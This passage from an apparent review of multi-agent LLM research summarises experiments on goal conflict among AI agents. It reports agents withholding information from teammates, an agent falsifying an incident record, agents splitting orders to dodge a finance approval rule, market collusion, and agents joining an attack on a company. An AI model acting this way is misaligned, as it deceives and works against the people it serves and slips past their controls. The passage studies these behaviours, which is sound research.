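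An employer could try to rule out harmful goals by controlling everything a driver does, but according to the paper, enforcing alignment usually makes a subordinate less able to deal with the unexpected. Likewise, a company that leaves its AI agents no freedom to pursue private interests may leave them unable to work around unexpected problems, such as a closed road.

### Measuring misalignment in a population

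Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a way to put a number on how far a group's goals conflict. For one subject, the score is the average over all pairs of agents of

*c* × √(*w*₁ × *w*₂),

where *c* is the probability that the two agents' goals are incompatible, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ show how much each cares about the subject, from 0 to 1.

If everyone cares fully and different goals always exclude each other, the score is the chance that two agents picked at random have different goals. Suppose six of ten agents want one thing and four want another. The score is then

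(2 × 6 × 4)/(10 × 9) ≈ 0.53.

Kierans and colleagues give an upper limit of (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* goals spread evenly through a population, or 0.5 for two goals. Their formula gives scores above that limit in small groups. For example, two agents with opposed goals score 1. The scores approach the limit only as the population grows.

In one of their own examples, a customer is shopping for household goods and wants to avoid impulse purchases. The retailer wants to clear its stock, and its recommendation program tries to make the bill as large as possible. Kierans and colleagues chose these values for illustration:

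| Pair | Incompatibility | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and program | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Retailer and program | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. For groceries, where all three get on better, it is 0.09, and the score across both subjects is 0.26.

The score averages together disagreements with two different causes. The retailer and its program disagree because the program's target isn't quite what the retailer wants, whereas the customer has separate interests. The score also measures only how far goals clash, not whether the clash distorts what the group does.

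Kierans and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The model gives a snapshot, so it has to be run again as goals change, and it leaves out cases in which one agent's goal helps another's. It also treats conflict as symmetric, but in the washing-machine company, cheap seals make the repair department's job harder, while faster repairs don't make seals more expensive. The model doesn't include hierarchy or differences in power either. If nine agents agree and one doesn't, the score is 0.2 whether or not the dissenter controls the bank account.

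## What groups of AI agents do in experiments and in use

If a researcher tells one AI agent to keep plenty of stock and another to save cash, and the two obstruct each other, the experiment shows that agents pursue the goals people give them, not that they develop interests of their own. Readers can usually tell which of these a study can test from the prompt, the text that describes an agent's situation and task. Some researchers gave every agent the same goal, while others wrote private interests into the prompt. A few described a game with payoffs and let the agents decide what to aim for.

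### Teams with one goal

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined teams of large language models (LLMs) that work on one user's task, in roles such as programmer and tester. They started from the observation that these teams often do little better than a single agent. Six human experts helped to sort the failures of teams from seven software frameworks. Across 1,642 records of teams at work, the failures divided as follows:

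| Category | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 32.3% |
| Verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 23.5% |

The failures classed as misalignment between agents show little sign that the agents had private interests. Agents withheld information in less than 1 per cent of failures. Better team design also raised success rates, by 9.4 per cent in one test and 15.6 per cent in another.

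Most of these failures also differ from the washing-machine case, where the buyers met their target. An agent that repeats a step or skips a check has failed at its own subgoal, and Hammond and colleagues would class much of this as miscoordination. The study is good evidence that teams can fail without private interests, but weaker evidence that they fail because their goals are badly divided.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lists similar mistakes in puzzles that several agents had to solve together. One theme, with 109 descriptions, is that agents moved without confirming the layout. Another, with 64, is that they stated a wrong count without confirming it. The electronics department lost value in the same way when it didn't know how many engineers were available, but the agents in the puzzles could have asked.

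Newer models also fail to ask colleagues for information they need. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, ran groups of agents more than 2,500 times on 488 tasks, with models such as Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok 4.6. In 374 of the tasks, each agent had its own files, but the agents' interests coincided and nothing gave them a reason to avoid asking each other. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had it. Whether agents contacted a colleague depended mostly on whether the task named the one who held the missing document.

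*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure, because a failure may have several causes. It covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often teams that answer correctly make the same mistakes.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave a group of agents one goal and removed every disadvantage of helping. Ten copies of the same model played 20 rounds and held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents lost nothing by sending messages, and they kept their own copy of any piece they sent.

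All the agents are instructed to cooperate and maximize the system's overall revenue. An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sending a piece doesn't change it. A selfish agent would have no immediate reason to send a piece and no reason to refuse.

With perfect cooperation, an agent requests its pieces of information in one round and submits its tasks in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted finished slightly more, 204 on average, because the information spread as the game went on. Yadav and colleagues measured eight models against that ceiling.

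They then automated half of the exchange. In one version, software made every useful request, and the agents only had to answer. In another, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The results for six of the models, as percentages of the ceiling, were:

| Model | No automation | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
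| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 performed close to the maximum when software shared the information, so it could clearly do the task, but it did badly when the result depended on its own answers to other agents. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were able to cooperate but withheld or delayed information. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared readily, while GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both requesting and providing information.

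The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld information is weaker than the evidence against o3 and GPT-5-mini. Without automation, o3-mini's truthful answers amounted to 95 per cent of the requests it received, compared with 60 per cent for o3 and 45 per cent for GPT-5-mini. A model consistently disposed to withhold information should have refused requests both with and without automation. o3-mini may have handled the larger number of requests from the software poorly.

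This experiment comes closest to showing a private interest that nobody wrote into the prompt. Some agents didn't share their pieces even though they knew the whole goal and who held each piece, which points to private interests. Withholding gained them nothing unless they wanted to do better than the others. Yadav and colleagues found some support for this motive when they hid the agents' progress from one another and a few models became less competitive. They also read 8,807 passages of the agents' private reasoning and found deliberate decisions to withhold, though they accept that such reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it.

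The game kept a separate score for every agent, which may have led them to compete by prompting the kind of learned pattern that Drexler describes. To show that the agents have a lasting interest in their own standing, the researchers would have to find the same agents putting it ahead of their instructions in other tasks.

The experiment also leaves open how ability affects cooperation. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability and its score, but they tested only eight models, so chance could easily hide a relation in either direction.

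### Free-riding in public goods games

Other experiments give agents a reason to be selfish. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, five agents drew on a shared resource such as a fishery and discussed each month how much to take. Smaller models usually depleted the resource.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied the opposite problem, in which agents contribute to a common fund. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In every round each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. If an agent contributes *c* and the *n* members of its group contribute *C* in total, it receives

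20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/*n*.

In a group of seven, each token an agent contributes produces 1.6 tokens for the group, of which the agent gets back about 0.23. Each agent ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. The programmers Clara and Dan faced the same free-rider problem, with effort in place of tokens.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. After contributing, all agents receive another 20 tokens, which those in the group with sanctions can spend on other members. Each token spent either gives a member 1 token or takes 3 away. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the models with one another and with people in a 2006 experiment. They counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

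| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

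The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less on average than the other models. o1-mini often explained that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. The older kind of model more often argued that contributing would encourage the others.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no goal in the prompt, and they attribute the differences between models to inherent tendencies. But the prompt wasn't neutral, because it showed each agent its cumulative payoff, and their example of an agent's record includes its rank. An agent that tries to earn the most tokens may simply have inferred that this is the aim of the game. The experiment shows which goals different models adopt when the prompt omits one, which matters to anyone who writes incomplete instructions, but it doesn't show that o1-mini would free-ride on a team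 whose goal its user had stated.

More recent work casts doubt on whether reasoning models have a particular problem with cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. When the agents played once, with no arrangement to support cooperation, all six models, reasoning or not, consistently chose the selfish option. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue selfish goals, so the agents that chose this option were following their instructions.

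Game results may still help predict how agents will work together. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links models' behaviour in cooperation games to their results in scientific teams. If the link holds more widely, a company could screen models with a cheap game before putting them in a team. But the company could not tell from such a prediction whether the models had private interests or were just bad at working together.

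### Shared tasks with private instructions

The most realistic coalition experiments give agents a joint task but different private payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent's motives in such cases as a private payoff and a shared team payoff. In all these experiments, the researchers assign the private payoffs.

In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, each agent reads a private brief about the person or company it serves. The tasks in which interests differ include contract negotiations, auctions and investigations of security incidents. Of 175 valid contracts that the agents agreed on, 73 could have been improved for one side without hurting the other. For example, if fast delivery is worth 10,000 to the buyer and costs the seller 4,000 to provide, a contract for slow delivery wastes 6,000 that they could have shared.

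It is unclear from the 73 contracts why the agents missed these gains. An agent may have hidden what its principal wanted in order to get a better price, or it may have overlooked a good deal. Repeating the negotiations and letting both agents read both briefs would help distinguish between these explanations. If the agents still missed gains, poor negotiating skill would be the more likely cause.

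The security tasks show more directly how a private instruction can defeat a shared goal. One agent had instructions to conceal which computer an attack had come from, while a colleague held the evidence. In one case the agent received proof of the true source and still entered a false one in the incident record. Under the tests for telling the two causes apart, this conflict counts as one of private interest, because more information did not end it. But the interest belonged to the fictional principal who wanted the cover-up, and the agent wouldn't have pursued it without the instructions.

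Many agents also served their own principals badly. Buyers' agents told sellers about private spending policies. A shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim of a shortage contradicted the warehouse records, but abandoned the purchase anyway. In another case, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the seller's agent had revealed confidential details about the incident while negotiating and scored 4 out of 10 on a separate check of its conduct.

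Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Failing to check does more harm when agents' interests differ, because a false claim may then be deliberate, whereas among agents with the same goal it is usually a mistake. Because the researchers labeled the records partly with software, and each model came with its own supporting software, they make claims about which failures occur but not about how often they occur in different models.

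Private interests don't always make a joint task harder. In *EnactToM* (2026), agents carry out physical tasks in a simulation, and some have private objectives as well as the team's. The model Kimi K2.5 scored 9.3 per cent on the hard tasks with private objectives, higher than on the hard cooperative tasks. A private objective can give an agent a clearer plan for its own part.

Goal conflict also creates new ways to fail. Some agents in these tasks pursued their private objective too early and damaged the shared plan, while others revealed it at once, which let their partners block it. Cooperative teams failed in simpler ways. For example, one agent opened a fridge but didn't tell the teammates who needed to know.

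### Business units in one organization

A company may also give its agents different interests without meaning to. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which one organization controls how all the agents work. The report, written for the Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government, offers guidance on finding failures but no new experiments.

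The report describes several ways agents for different business units might put their own results first. An agent may shirk or withhold information that would weaken its case. Agents with a common deadline may also reach a compromise that is bad for every unit or puts most of the burden on one. Reid and colleagues expect these problems mainly where no central agent coordinates the work and where agents interact long enough to adapt to one another.

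In the main example, which is hypothetical, a retailer's inventory agent tries to have products available whenever customers order, while its cash-flow agent tries to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The inventory agent orders three months of spare stock. The cash-flow agent delays the orders, so the inventory agent marks them all as critical. The cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits large orders into several of $9,999.

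Suppose the retailer needs goods worth $45,000 and could get a 5 per cent discount on a single order. Splitting the purchase into five orders of $9,000 avoids approval but loses the $2,250 discount. Neither agent's target includes the discount, so both can report good results while the company pays more.

Modularization causes this problem, although Reid and colleagues call it one of mixed motives. The company set both targets, and neither agent had a goal before that. "Mixed motives" would be accurate if each agent served a manager who cared about the size of their own budget. The agents might then behave in the same way, but a new target from head office would not remove the managers' interest in their budgets.

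In the proposed tests, the company would first simulate several months of purchases and record each agent's score on its own measure, along with the company's profit. Another language model would label changes to orders as cooperative, hostile or attempts to get round a rule. Every week, the testers would compare stock and cash levels with the best combinations the company could have achieved. If the agents kept splitting orders while their own scores stayed high and profit fell, their targets would conflict with the company's interests.

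Testers can look for shirking by examining how the agents divide the work and how well each agent's share matches its abilities. They can look for withheld information by comparing an agent's messages with what it knew at the time, and by repeating the test with stronger or weaker incentives to mislead. If testers find nothing serious in a simulation, the company would move to a closed copy of the real system, then a small trial, and finally monitored use.

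These measures would detect a conflict but not its cause. To find the cause, the company could give both agents the goal of maximizing total profit, let both see all the figures, and run the purchases again. If the agents still split orders, the testers would have to check whether the managers had instructed them to, or whether one of the agents could not work out which orders were best.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents may behave differently in a simple game than in real work, where the best possible result is often unknown. A high success rate can also hide that one agent has exploited another. In July 2025 they had little evidence from actual use, and they expected companies to keep quiet about failures that might harm their reputation.

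### Which remedies have worked

Yadav and colleagues separately tested remedies for inability and unwillingness to cooperate. Explicit instructions to ask for what one needs, send when asked and submit immediately roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill. Models that withheld information improved when each truthful answer earned the sender a 10 per cent bonus. Hiding the agents' progress from one another had mixed results, because it also deprived some of the stronger models of useful information. These results fit the idea that a remedy has to match the cause, although the bonus worked on agents that had nothing to gain from withholding information.

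The evidence on sanctions is weaker. In the public goods game, models that more often chose the group with sanctions usually earned more. But because the agents chose their own group, cooperative models may have preferred sanctions without needing them to cooperate. GPT-4o-mini never free-rode, although it chose sanctions only 59 per cent of the time, while o3-mini at medium effort always chose them and contributed just over half its tokens.

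Sanctions can also waste much of the gain from cooperation that they are meant to protect. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the group loses 4. Agents that contribute *c* tokens on average should earn an average of 40 + 0.6*c* tokens a round before sanctions. For o3-mini at high effort, that is about 47.5, but it earned only about 37, less than the 40 it would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. This figure comes from a single run, but it shows that agents can contribute a fair amount and still lose by punishing one another.

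Tewolde and colleagues compared four other remedies. One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player receives 3 and the other nothing. Each remedy can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- **Repetition:** The players meet again and can punish an earlier betrayal.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners but see how each new partner has behaved before.
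- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Suppose it cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. A player whose partner uses the mediator then gets 2 by using it too, and at most 1 by acting alone.
- **Contract:** The players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose a defector must pay the other 1.5. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting now brings 1.5 instead of 3, while cooperating still brings 2. Against a defector, cooperating brings 1.5 and defecting 1.

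Tewolde and colleagues prove that each remedy can support any result that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. But the proof doesn't guarantee that players will reach such a result, so experiments are needed to find out what agents do.

In those experiments, contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. Under the contract, players can also see who defected and charge only that player, which Holmström's teams could not do.

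The researchers also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common, and cooperation increased under the remedies. This qualifies Hendrycks's argument from selection, since competition favours cooperation when the rules make it profitable. Most agents still gave self-interest as at least part of their reason for cooperating, so they would have reason to defect without the contracts.

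More communication doesn't help by itself. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that changing the channel agents used to exchange messages had no consistent effect on results. In their tasks, agents caught errors in one another's work only when the procedure forced a comparison, such as an automatic check that rejected mismatched results. When a security agent warned that a malicious software package should be blocked, the procedure didn't enforce the warning, and the engineer's agent released the package anyway.

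### When cooperation becomes collusion

Some agents cooperate against the people they work for, or against the rules of the system they belong to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test that July. This failure differs from conflict inside a coalition because better cooperation among the agents makes it worse.

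In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, agents colluded only when the researchers' prompt suggested it. Given that suggestion, some buyers' agents colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused, depending on the model. These results cover a limited set of markets.

The contract that charges a defector 1.5 could also support collusion. Suppose the players are two shops that can cooperate by keeping prices high or defect by undercutting each other. With the contract, each shop earns 2 instead of 1, at their customers' expense. One of the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used rewards two players for both naming a high price. The researchers count this as cooperation because they measure only the players' payoffs.

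A bonus for sharing information has a similar drawback. It could get a reluctant agent to help a colleague in the same company, but in a sale it would reward the buyer's agent for telling the seller the buyer's spending limit. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents already revealed such limits too readily.

Better rules can sometimes prevent deception without requiring agents to trust one another. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, the highest authorized bid won regardless of what the bidders claimed, so the seller didn't have to find out who was lying. Deceptive buyers lost to honest ones who bid their full value. This works for an auction because everybody can agree which bid is highest, but many joint tasks have no such simple measure.
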